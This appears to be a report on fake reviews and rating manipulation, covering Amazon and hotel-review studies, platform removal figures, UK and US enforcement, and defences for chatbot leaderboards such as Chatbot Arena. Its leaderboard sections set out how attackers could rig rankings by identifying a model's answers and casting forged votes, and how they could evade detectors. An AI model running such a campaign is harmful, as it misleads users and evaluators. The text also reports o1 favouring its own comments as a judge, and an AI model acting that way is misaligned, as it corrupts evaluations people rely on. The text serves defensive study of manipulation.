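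Amazon ranks products by sales, with 1 as the best seller. Successful campaigns left products with rank numbers about 31% lower than the purge would have left them. (The paper expresses the same gap as rank numbers 45.5% higher after the purge.) Moving the purge date four weeks earlier or later in the analysis made the effect disappear, as expected if the purge caused it. But the purge happened in mid-March 2020, when Americans were beginning to stay at home because of the pandemic and demand for some kinds of product changed abruptly. The analysis accounts for changes that affected all products equally, but not for those that affected only some.

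Both studies describe fakery by people. The data predate ChatGPT, and the reviewers in the Facebook groups wrote their own text and were paid the price of a product such as a humidifier or a phone charger. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a paper for the advocacy group Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes markets for fake Amazon and Google reviews that still operate openly, often on Facebook.

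### What purchase checks change

Requiring a purchase makes a fake review more expensive. On Expedia, this kept out most of the cheating that Mayzlin and colleagues inferred on TripAdvisor. It did much less on Amazon, where the fake reviewers had bought the product. Among the products that He and colleagues followed, 98% of the reviews that Amazon later deleted carried its "verified purchase" badge, as did 96% of the reviews it kept. The badge therefore did little to distinguish the two groups, and a platform that gave verified reviews extra weight would have given it to the fakes too.

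A seller can recover the cost of a fake review with a few extra sales. On a $25 product that costs $15 to make, the seller refunds the buyer and loses the product, Amazon's commission, sales tax and the PayPal fee, about $19 in all. An ordinary sale earns $8 after Amazon's 8% commission, so the seller needs 2.4 extra sales to break even. If the product costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1. Faking reviews is therefore more profitable for cheap products with high markups, which are often worse products.

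Purchase checks also affect whether fake reviews are mostly positive or negative. To post a fake bad review on Amazon, a seller has to buy the rival's product at full price, and the benefit is spread over all the competing products. He and colleagues therefore think fake bad reviews are unlikely there, whereas TripAdvisor, which required no purchase, seems to have had many. An analyst who wants a correction to allow for false ratings could expect most of them to be positive on a site with purchase checks.

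Expedia's booking requirement also excludes honest reviews. The average hotel had 42 reviews on Expedia and 120 on TripAdvisor. Some of that difference must reflect the popularity of the sites, but a guest who booked by phone could not review the hotel on Expedia. Guests who could were happier or easier to please, and gave five stars 48.5% of the time, compared with 38.1% on TripAdvisor. Nobody knows which group was closer to the opinion of all the hotel's guests. Sterner describes this trade-off between manipulation and selection bias.

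Each review also changes a hotel's average more when there are fewer reviews. For the average hotel, a single one-star review lowers the Expedia average by 0.07 stars and the TripAdvisor average by 0.02. Two fake one-star reviews that got past Expedia's check would therefore lower the hotel's average there about as much as six would on TripAdvisor, though the cheat would have to pay for two nights to post them on Expedia.

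### Why removal counts don't measure fakery

Platforms now publish how many reviews they remove. According to Google's *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*, the company blocked or removed more than 292 million reviews that broke its rules in 2025 and published more than a billion. Trustpilot (2026) reported removing 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025. It removed 4.5 million in 2024, according to TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI*, and automated systems removed 90% of those. The 2024 removals were about 7% of the 61 million reviews users posted on Trustpilot that year.

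We can't tell from these numbers whether Google Maps has more fake reviews than Trustpilot. Google's total covers everything that breaks its rules, which may include abuse and irrelevant posts, and it counts reviews that Google blocked before anyone saw them. A spammer who submits the same review a thousand times could add a thousand to the count.

The trend on one site is no easier to read. Trustpilot's removals rose by 73% in a year, but Trustpilot also introduced new fraud-detection technology in 2025. Here are two invented histories that would both produce its published totals:

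| | Fakes posted, 2024 | Fakes posted, 2025 | Share caught, 2024 | Share caught, 2025 | Fakes left, 2024 | Fakes left, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection improved | 10 million | 10 million | 45% | 78% | 5.5 million | 2.2 million |
| Fakery grew | 7.5 million | 13 million | 60% | 60% | 3.0 million | 5.2 million |

Readers of the site would be much better off in 2025 under one history and much worse off under the other. To tell which one happened, Trustpilot would need to estimate how many fakes it missed, which it could do only by investigating a random sample of the reviews it had left up.

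The counts also include mistakes, which differ between platforms. He and colleagues found that Amazon's deleted reviews were longer than the ones it kept, while an earlier study of Yelp found that its filter was less likely to remove long reviews. The fakes on the two sites may differ, or one of the filters may have been wrong about length. Some researchers have used reviews that Yelp filtered out as a stand-in for fake ones, so their results depend on the filter's accuracy.

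Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers He and colleagues had caught buying reviews. But the deletions took more than 100 days on average, with a median of 53, while the median campaign lasted six days. A yearly total of deletions would count these reviews as removed, although most had already had their effect.

Estimates of the overall share of fakes are even less informative. In a 2026 press release, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) repeats a claim that "up to 50%" of online reviews are fake. That figure has no lower limit, so it is compatible with almost any amount of fakery.

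### How many reviews do machines write?

None of these removal totals counts machine-written reviews separately. An independent estimate requires running a detector over a sample of reviews, and the detector's errors matter most when machine-written reviews are rare.

Suppose a detector flags 5% of a site's reviews. If it catches 60% of machine-written reviews and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, the true share of machine-written reviews is (5 − 2) / (60 − 2), or about 5%. If it wrongly flags 4% of human reviews, the true share is (5 − 4) / (60 − 4), or less than 2%. A two-point rise in the false-alarm rate therefore cuts the estimate by almost two thirds.

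Even an accurate figure for machine-written reviews would not give the share of fakes, because people can use machines to write honest reviews and can write fake ones themselves. A recent case in Singapore suggests that sellers of fake reviews use both machines and people. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) describes a service that, according to the country's competition and consumer regulator, supplied fake reviews to about 100 businesses. The service allegedly combined machine-written reviews with reviews by people recruited on the messaging app Telegram and gave clients a dashboard for managing their ratings.

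The incentive to cheat may also be growing as shoppers ask chatbots for recommendations. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) reports Trustpilot research that found this makes customer reviews more commercially valuable. Trustpilot profits if businesses believe that, but the finding seems plausible.

### Laws against fake reviews

In February 2019, before it had a specific rule on fake reviews, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against a company that had bought reviews of its weight-loss supplement on Amazon. Its rule on consumer reviews took effect in October 2024. The rule bans fake reviews, including machine-written ones, and bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. It also bans a business from hiding reviews because they are negative while implying that it shows most or all of them. Courts can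 fine businesses that knowingly break the rule. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies.

The UK's ban on fake reviews, and on paid reviews that don't disclose the payment, came into force in April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Sites that publish reviews must take reasonable steps against both. The CMA can decide for itself that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Its guidance applies the law to overall ratings, review counts and rankings, according to the law firm RPC's briefing *CMA launches 5 x investigations into fake and misleading review practices*. A bias-corrected score would presumably count as an overall rating, so a platform that published one could be liable if the score misled people.

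In July 2025 the CMA checked more than 100 websites and found that over half might be breaking the law, according to BCLP's *CMA steps up enforcement on fake and misleading reviews*. It sent 54 advisory letters, and 90% of the recipients made changes. In March 2026 it opened its investigations into five companies, which CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews* describes:

| Company | What the CMA is investigating |
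| --- | --- |
| Autotrader and Feefo | Whether one-star reviews of car sellers went unpublished and didn't count towards star ratings |
| Just Eat | Whether its rating system inflated the stars of some restaurants and grocers |
| Dignity | Whether it asked staff to write positive reviews of its crematoria |
| Pasta Evangelists | Whether it offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews |

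The CMA has not concluded that any of these companies broke the law. Only the Dignity and Pasta Evangelists cases concern who wrote the reviews and why. The Autotrader and Feefo case concerns honest complaints that may have been left out, which would be selection bias created by a business. The Just Eat case concerns how a platform turns ratings into a score.

All five investigations were still open on 14 October 2026, when Emma Cochrane, who runs the CMA's consumer protection work, reviewed its progress in *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026). She reported £11.8 million in fines since April, but the settled cases she names are about pricing. It is therefore too early to say whether the ban has reduced fakery, and it would be hard to tell anyway because, as with removal counts, more cases could mean more cheating or more investigators.

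### How corrected estimates fare on live platforms

All of this evidence concerns ratings that were not corrected for selection bias. Mayzlin and colleagues compared the shares of reviews at different star levels, and He and colleagues followed the average rating of new reviews. Outsiders can rarely make the correction because they don't know how many customers left no review. Platforms know the number, but they seldom publish a corrected score beside the uncorrected one.

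An invented example shows why results for plain ratings don't apply when sellers pay for reviews. A product has 1,000 buyers, of whom 700 are satisfied. Satisfied buyers post a review 1% of the time and dissatisfied ones 4%, so the product gets 7 positive reviews and 12 negative ones. The seller then refunds 15 other buyers in exchange for positive reviews.

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Plain positive share | Corrected for response rates |
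| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest reviews only | 7 | 12 | 37% | 70% |
| With 15 refunded reviews | 22 | 12 | 65% | 88% |

The true figure is 70%. The fakes bring the plain share closer to it because they offset, by chance, honest buyers' tendency to complain. An observer who judged only by accuracy would conclude that the fakes had helped. The corrected estimate was exact before the campaign and is 18 points too high after it, because the correction counts each refunded review as 100 satisfied buyers.

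The platform could notice that something was wrong because the 34 reviews, corrected in this way, represent 2,500 buyers, but the product has had only 1,015. A researcher who sees the reviews but not the purchases can't make this comparison.

Fake reviews can distort a test of bias corrections even when private data on true quality exist. Guo and colleagues tested their corrections against private hotel ratings and attributed the gap between those and the public reviews to who chose to post. But if hotels had written some of the public reviews, part of that gap was manipulation, and each correction would have looked better or worse because of an error it was never designed to fix.

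To separate the two, a platform would have to survey a random sample of buyers and identify which of its public reviews were false. It could then compute the corrected estimate with and without the false reviews and compare both with the survey. Amazon has deleted enough reviews to attempt this, although the deleted reviews are only a rough proxy for the false ones. In He and colleagues' sample of products, the reviews Amazon deleted averaged 4.65 stars and those it kept averaged 4.24. Amazon deleted 43% of the reviews, so the plain average was about 0.18 stars higher before the deletions than after. The effect of these deletions on a corrected average would depend on how many buyers each deleted review represented, which only Amazon could work out.

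## What tests of defences show

Outsiders can't see how Amazon's deletions changed a corrected average, but they can test a defence in a simulation, where they know which ratings are false. The test is most useful if the simulated attacker knows the defence and adapts to it. It should also measure the harm to honest ratings, since almost every defence changes who rates or how much a rating counts.

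### Making votes expensive

The $440 price of an attack on an undefended Arena comes from a formula that Huang and colleagues give in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*:

cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of the detector

An action is a conversation or a vote, and the detector is the software that recognizes the target model's answers. On an undefended site, one account can perform every action almost for free, so the detector is the only significant expense. To build it, the attacker collects 50 answers to a prompt from each of about 30 models and trains a classifier on them. That costs at most $2.20 per prompt, and the researchers used 200 prompts.

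Each defence at the point of entry raises one part of the formula. A login raises the price of an account, a rate limit raises the number of accounts an attacker needs, and a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, raises the price of an action. A site can also ignore votes on previously used prompts, so the attacker must train a new detector each time.

The table applies these defences to the attack that used 206,000 conversations and 3,127 votes to move Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first in the replay. The rate limit and the CAPTCHA price are invented. The $3 price per account is the price of a verified phone number in the Community Notes estimate.

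| Defence | Cost to the attacker |
| --- | --- |
| None | $440 |
| A CAPTCHA for every conversation, at a tenth of a cent each | $206 more |
| 20 conversations a day per account, attack finished in one day | $30,900 more |
| 20 conversations a day per account, attack spread over ten days | $3,090 more |
| A new prompt for every vote | $6,900 |
| A new prompt for every conversation | $453,000 |

A patient attacker can get around most of the rate limit. The prompt rule looks much stronger, but only if an abandoned conversation also uses up its prompt. Its strength also depends on the attacker needing a new classifier for each prompt, which is no longer true. Fleisig and colleagues identified open models by calculating the probability each candidate model assigned to the answer, which works on any prompt. When the method's confidence was highest, it was right more than 80% of the time for all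 but one of seven open models. For three OpenAI models, whose probabilities aren't public, a cruder comparison was right 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Prompt rules are even less effective against a model's owner, who has the strongest motive to cheat. Huang and colleagues point out that the owner can recognise the model's answers in the Arena by checking them against a log of everything it writes, or by hiding a watermark in its text.

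Defences also burden honest users. Huang and colleagues suggest setting the rate limit at a point such as the median of honest use, which would sometimes stop half of all honest users. They expect a login to be no burden for most people, who already have an email address or phone number, but warn that people may behave differently once they aren't anonymous. Anyone who leaves at the login page also contributes no ratings, so the defence can add selection bias, as Expedia's booking requirement did.

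For thumbs data, these prices are low. In the earlier thin-topic example, 25 false thumbs-up raised the corrected estimate by ten points. If the operator allowed each account one rating, the attacker would need 25 accounts, which would cost $75 at $3 each.

Proof of personhood is a stricter form of login. The platform accepts an account only if its owner has shown, for example with an iris scan or a government document, that they are a real person with no other account. This stops one party from posing as many people, but not from paying many real people to leave ratings. The reviewers that He and colleagues found on Facebook were real customers, and hiring 25 of them at the typical commission of $6 would cost $150. There seems to be no published test of how well proof of personhood protects a rating score. It would also exclude people who lack the documents or don't want to hand over biometric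 data.

### Spotting voters who don't vote like the others

Huang and colleagues also tested a way to detect false voters after they have started voting. Honest voters broadly agree about which models are better, so past votes show how likely an honest voter is to make each choice. The operator multiplies these probabilities over all of an account's votes, then simulates many honest voters and flags the account if fewer than 1% of them have a record at least as improbable.

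Suppose every contest pairs a strong model with a weak one that honest voters choose 10% of the time. A careless attacker votes at random in contests that don't involve the target.

| Votes per account | Flag if the weak model won at least | Honest voters flagged | Coin-flippers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 times | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 5 times | 0.2% | 62% |
| 20 | 7 times | 0.2% | 94% |

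The test works well on accounts with long records, but the average Arena user in the replay log cast only 3.5 votes, so an attacker who spreads votes thinly across many accounts looks normal. Short records are also why an influence limiter does little for thumbs data. Among 10,000 honest voters with 20 votes each, the test would flag about 24. These would be people with unusual needs, such as speakers of a language in which the weak model is better, so deleting their votes would make the remaining sample less representative.

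In experiments, the test could identify attackers who voted at random between models other than the target. It failed when attackers copied the public ranking for those votes, because they then agreed with the honest majority on everything except the target.

One defence is to add random noise to the scores before releasing them, which makes the published ranking slightly wrong. An attacker who copies that ranking makes the same mistakes, and the operator can look for them. More noise made attackers easier to detect but moved models further from their true ranks.

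On a rough calculation, this trade seems poor. Suppose model A leads model B by 50 points, so that honest voters prefer A 57% of the time, but the published ranking shows B ahead by 50. A copier would then vote for A 43% of the time. To detect 90% of copiers with a 1% false-alarm rate, the operator would need about 160 votes on such pairs from each account. Meanwhile, every reader of the leaderboard would see A and B in the wrong order.

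An adaptive attacker has easier options than copying. If the operator adds different noise to each user's ranking, as Huang and colleagues propose, someone with 100 accounts can average the 100 rankings to remove most of the noise. The attacker can also vote sincerely whenever the target is absent. The target appears in about one conversation in 65, so an account with 65 votes would have cast about one false vote.

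Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose choices always help the same model, and stopping people from viewing many contests without voting. The second rule would hinder an attacker who can recognize only the target and abandons every other conversation. But an attacker who recognizes all the models would vote in every contest anyway, and in Min and colleagues' replay, doing so raised the target faster. Fleisig and colleagues concede that false votes remain hard to detect when a group divides them among its members or each member falsifies only a few.

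### Capping the weights

If false ratings will get in, the operator can limit the effect of each one, most simply by capping the weights that a correction gives to rare kinds of record. Kim tested caps on the doubly robust estimator in the setting where weights are largest, with some types of person almost always or almost never getting the treatment. The attacker added 2% false records and chose new ones for each cap. The true effect was 0.5.

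| Largest weight allowed | Typical error under attack |
| --- | --- |
| No cap | 1.37 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.23 |

The tightest cap removed five-sixths of the error, but the remaining error was still almost half the size of the effect. On clean data the typical error fell slightly, from 0.070 to 0.062, so the cap did not seem to reduce accuracy. However, both of the estimator's models were correct in this test, and a correct outcome model makes errors in the weights harmless. Kim warns that a cap can add bias when the outcome model is wrong.

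The thin-topic example shows how large that bias can be with plain inverse-probability weighting, which has no outcome model. The two topics have equal traffic, but each rating stands for 10 interactions in the busy topic and 200 in the thin one. The operator caps the weight at 50 and divides the weighted sum of ratings by the total weight. The busy topic's quality is 60%.

| | Thin topic is also 60% good | Thin topic is 20% good |
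| --- | --- | --- |
| True quality | 60% | 40% |
| No cap, honest ratings | 60% | 40% |
| No cap, 25 false thumbs-up | 70% | 60% |
| Cap of 50, honest ratings | 60% | 52% |
| Cap of 50, 25 false thumbs-up | 67% | 60% |

When the topics are equally good, the cap reduces the damage from ten points to seven and has no downside. When the thin topic is worse, the cap partly restores the selection bias that the weights are meant to remove. The capped estimate is then 12 points too high before any attack, and under attack it is as wrong as the uncapped estimate.

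In Kim's analysis of people who quit smoking, a cap of five changed the estimated weight gain only from 3.40 to 3.42 kg. The worst 16 added records could still move that estimate by 1.12 to 1.21 kg, compared with 1.34 to 1.48 kg without the cap.

### Discounting unusual outcomes

A cap limits the weight that a record gets for coming from a rare group. Outlier-resistant methods instead reduce the weight of records with unusual outcomes. Harada and Fujisawa (2022), in *Outlier-Resistant Estimators for Average Treatment Effect in Causal Inference*, multiply each inverse-probability weight by a factor that shrinks towards zero as the outcome gets further from the estimated average. They simulated 100 people whose true average outcome was 3 and replaced some outcomes with values around 18. These are the typical errors:

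| Share of false values | Plain inverse-probability weighting | Weighted median | Outlier-resistant weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 5% | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 1.68 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 3.15 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The defence increases error by about a fifth on clean data but greatly reduces it under contamination. The last column uses the strongest discount tested. A weak discount gave an error of 2.26 with 20% false values, so an analyst who chose the setting badly would get much less protection.

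Some bias also remains when false values are more common in some groups of people than in others. In that version of the test, the error with 20% false values rose from 0.41 to 0.50. When Harada and Fujisawa added their discount to the doubly robust estimator in the obvious way, it lost its protection against a wrong response model, and restoring that protection required an estimate of the share of false values.

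All of this depends on false values lying far from the true ones. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't allow that, and an attacker who knows the method can keep false values close to the true ones. Star ratings are little better, because a fake five-star review looks like the most common kind of honest one. On a product that averages 4.5 stars, one-star complaints are the unusual ratings, so the method would discount honest buyers who received a faulty item.

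### Changing how a leaderboard counts wins

To limit what a company can gain by adding copies of a model, Fleisig and colleagues use Nauru's variant of the Borda count, which gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. Adding many weak candidates matters much less under this harmonic rule, and researchers who studied Nauru's elections found strategic nomination far less effective there than in Kiribati.

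To imitate the rule, they first ranked the models by win rate, then refit the Bradley–Terry model, counting the wins of high-ranked models more heavily. A setting between 0 and 1 moves the weights from equal (0) to fully harmonic (1). For each setting, they measured how many places a model could gain from adding ten copies of the rival that helped it most.

| Setting | Largest gain | Average gain | Agreement with the ordinary ranking (1 = identical) |
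| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15 places | 2.7 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 14 places | 2.7 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.6 | 0.97 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.8 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.4 | 0.85 |

They prefer 0.75, which almost halves the largest gain but leaves the average gain unchanged or slightly higher. They chose this setting using the same 55 models on which they measured the gains, so it may do less well on another leaderboard.

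The paper does not test the rule against false votes, and the rule could increase their effect. At a setting of 0.75, each win counts 1.0 for the model in first place and 0.625 for the model in second. False votes that lifted a model from second to first in the preliminary ranking would raise the value of every win it already had by 60%.

### The trouble with giving every topic equal weight

Fleisig and colleagues recommend sorting prompts into groups and weighting each group equally to counter an attacker who sends sincere votes on carefully chosen prompts. These fixed weights also give each vote in a rarely used language more influence.

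Suppose a leaderboard has 100,000 contests involving the target model, with 91,000 in English and 1,000 in each of nine other languages, including Hungarian. The target wins 80% of its contests in Hungarian and 50% in every other language. For simplicity, the score is the share of contests won.

| | Every contest counts equally | Every language counts equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 50.3% | 53.0% |
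| 10,000 more honest contests in Hungarian | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| 1,000 false votes in Finnish | 50.8% | 55.5% |

Weighting all languages equally makes the flood of Hungarian prompts useless, but multiplies the effect of the Finnish votes by five. Weighting each language by its true share of use would avoid that increase in this example, but an attacker can inflate the measured share with extra traffic. The operator could take the shares from an earlier period. It could also count people instead of conversations, and an attacker would then have to pay for accounts again.

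Fleisig and colleagues also sketch a version of Bradley–Terry that pools evidence across similar prompts and answers, so that each additional copy of a contest adds less evidence. They present it as theory and have not tested it.

### Stating how many forged votes a lead could survive

An operator can leave the votes unchanged and publish how much forgery it would take to undermine a claim. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives this amount for claims that one model beats another.

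The method treats the evidence as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each contest between A and B, stakes a fixed fraction of the money on A. With a 10% stake, for example, the money grows by 10% when A wins, shrinks by 10% when B wins and stays the same after a tie. If A is no better than B, these bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. Reaching $20 at any point is therefore good evidence that A is better, provided that every vote is genuine.

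A forged win for A can multiply the gambler's money by at most 1.1, so the method divides the money by 1.1 once for each forged vote it allows for. The certified corruption budget is the largest number of forged votes that leaves at least $20. If A has won 600 contests and B 400, the gambler has about $3.4 million, and the budget is 126 forged votes. With no allowance for luck, it would take 200 forged wins to produce that lead between equal models.

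An attacker who can change recorded votes after seeing them does more damage, because each loss changed to a win multiplies the money by 1.1 / 0.9. The same lead survives only 60 such changes.

The method issues no certificate for close contests. If A leads by 5,100 to 4,900, no fixed stake would have turned the dollar into more than about $7.40. The full method averages the results of 14 gamblers with different stakes, since small stakes suit long records and narrow leads. Khosravi and Huo prove that no valid method can do much better in the long run when votes are independent and there are no ties.

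They replayed attacks on three pairs of models from a log of 1.8 million Arena votes. In each case the attacker promoted the slightly worse model and cast all the forged votes in one burst. These are the shares of replays in which each method made a false claim:

| Method | No forged votes | 100 forged votes | 400 forged votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary confidence interval, updated as votes arrive | 7% | 40% | 100% |
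| Betting with no allowance for forgery | 0% | 22% | 99% |
| Test that allows a fixed share of false votes at every step | 1% | 13% | 28% |
| Certified corruption budget | 0% | 1% | 1% |

The guarantee also covers attackers who watch every published certificate and choose when to attack. But the operator must use the certificate designed for the type of attack. When the attacker changed 100 recorded votes instead of adding new ones, the certificate for forged votes was false in every replay, while the certificate for changed votes was false in 1% of replays.

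On the real log, clear leads could withstand about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, while the lead in the closest of the four tracked pairs could withstand about 200. When the method had to cover every pair of models at once, it couldn't certify that GPT-4o was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

To change a claim about a single pair of models, an attacker has to forge votes in contests between those two. False votes on other models and extra copies of a rival can change an ordinary ranking, but they don't affect this claim. If Arena drew all 8,256 pairs of 129 models equally often, an attacker would need about 16 million conversations to cast 2,000 votes on one pair.

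The certificate can also account for selective publication. One developer privately tested 27 variants of a model on Arena and could publish the best. In the example with 10% stakes, choosing the luckiest of 27 uses up about 35 forged votes of the budget, which the operator can deduct only if it knows how many variants there were.

Readers still have to judge for themselves whether 2,000 forged votes are plausible. The certificate also covers only people who vote, so a certified lead among Arena's visitors may not exist among all chatbot users. Similarly, a certificate for thumbs data would add no information about users who don't rate.

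### Asking a random sample

Selection bias and manipulation both depend on people choosing which interactions to rate. An operator can instead choose interactions at random, then ask the users about them or send them to trusted judges. X's filter for Community Notes asks users, and an anchor set uses trusted judges.

The sample doesn't have to be large. For a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence, the number of labels is

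1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384.2, so 385

Estimating the share of good answers with a five-point margin of error takes about 385 labels in the worst case, when half the answers are good. That number is nearly the same whether the chatbot gave ten thousand answers or ten million. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels, about 1,540. Separate estimates for 18 topics, each with a five-point margin, would take 6,930.

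If a judge needs five minutes per answer, 385 labels take about 32 hours of work. Most companies can do this once a month, but not every day for every topic.

An anchor set also shows whether users' clicking has changed. If a week brings 500 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down, and the judges find 60% of the sampled answers good, the earlier formula implies that dissatisfied users click three times as readily as satisfied ones (between 2.4 and 3.7 times, given the margin of error). Suppose the next week brings 500 thumbs-up and 2,000 thumbs-down. With the same ratio, the corrected estimate drops to 43%. If a new anchor set still gives 60%, the answers haven't become much worse, and either users have become quicker to complain or somebody is adding false clicks. The operator can't determine which from the judges' labels.

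The five-point margin excludes the error from users who decline to respond. If the platform invites 1,284 users and 385 respond, 70% of them satisfied, the true share of satisfied users among those invited could be anywhere from 21% to 91%. The low end assumes that everyone who didn't respond is dissatisfied, and the high end assumes that they are all satisfied.

Attackers also benefit when honest users don't respond to rating requests. If 5% of accounts are fake and always respond, while honest users respond 10% of the time, the fake accounts supply 34% of the ratings. If reminders or payment raised the honest response rate to 50%, the fake accounts' share would fall to 10%. So soliciting ratings makes manipulation much harder only when most honest users respond.

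Judges don't refuse to rate conversations, though users might not allow the operator to show them private ones. They also make mistakes. If they approve 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, a chatbot whose true quality is 40% scores 48%. An operator who knows these error rates can undo the bias by subtracting 20 points from the score and dividing by 0.7, but this widens the five-point margin of error to about seven points. Using a language model as the judge would be cheaper, but o1 favoured its own comments in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and a chatbot's maker would probably be tempted to use its own model.

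An attacker can't rate the answers in an anchor set but can influence which answers it contains. Suppose 70% of 10,000 honest conversations are good, and a rival adds 2,500 on problems that the chatbot gets wrong 80% of the time. A random sample of all the traffic would then put quality at about 60%, even if every label were correct. The operator could instead sample accounts and then take one conversation from each, so the rival would need 2,500 accounts to have the same effect. These measures don't protect the public from an operator who wants a flattering score, because the operator chooses the judges.

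### Warning readers instead of correcting the score

A platform could also keep suspicious ratings but mark them and let readers decide. Ocean (2023), in *Weighting ratings*, tested this with 775 people recruited online. Each person saw the star ratings of ten products and services and judged the quality of each from 0 to 100. Some saw part of the one-star and five-star bars coloured red to mark suspicious ratings. Others first read about fake reviews in the news, and some got both treatments.

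The flags, the news stories and the combination of the two did not change the average judgment by a statistically significant amount. Each alone had almost no effect, and the combination had only a slightly larger one. Ocean concludes that people rely mainly on the average rating and that this is hard to change, although the abstract notes that flags may make judgments of some products less extreme.

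The null result is less surprising given that Ocean chose the flagged ratings so that removing them would leave the average unchanged. For example, a smartwatch with 109 ratings had 17 one-star and 13 five-star ratings flagged in red, and its average was 2.7 stars with or without them. A reader who judged by the average would have reached the same judgment whether or not they ignored the flagged ratings. Flags might matter more in a real campaign, which pushes ratings in one direction, but only if readers recalculated the average in their heads.

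Ocean also used this experiment and an earlier one with 501 people to estimate how much weight people gave to each star level. Participants discounted five-star ratings somewhat, gave a lot of weight to one-star ratings, and treated everything from three stars up as similarly good. People therefore seem to have some natural protection against fake praise but little against fake complaints, which Meng and colleagues also found harder to recognize than fake praise.

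If readers mostly use the average, a platform that is confident some ratings are false would help them more by excluding those ratings from the average than by red-flagging them. But any honest complaint it wrongly excluded would no longer count towards the score, whereas a red flag would at least have left the complaint visible.
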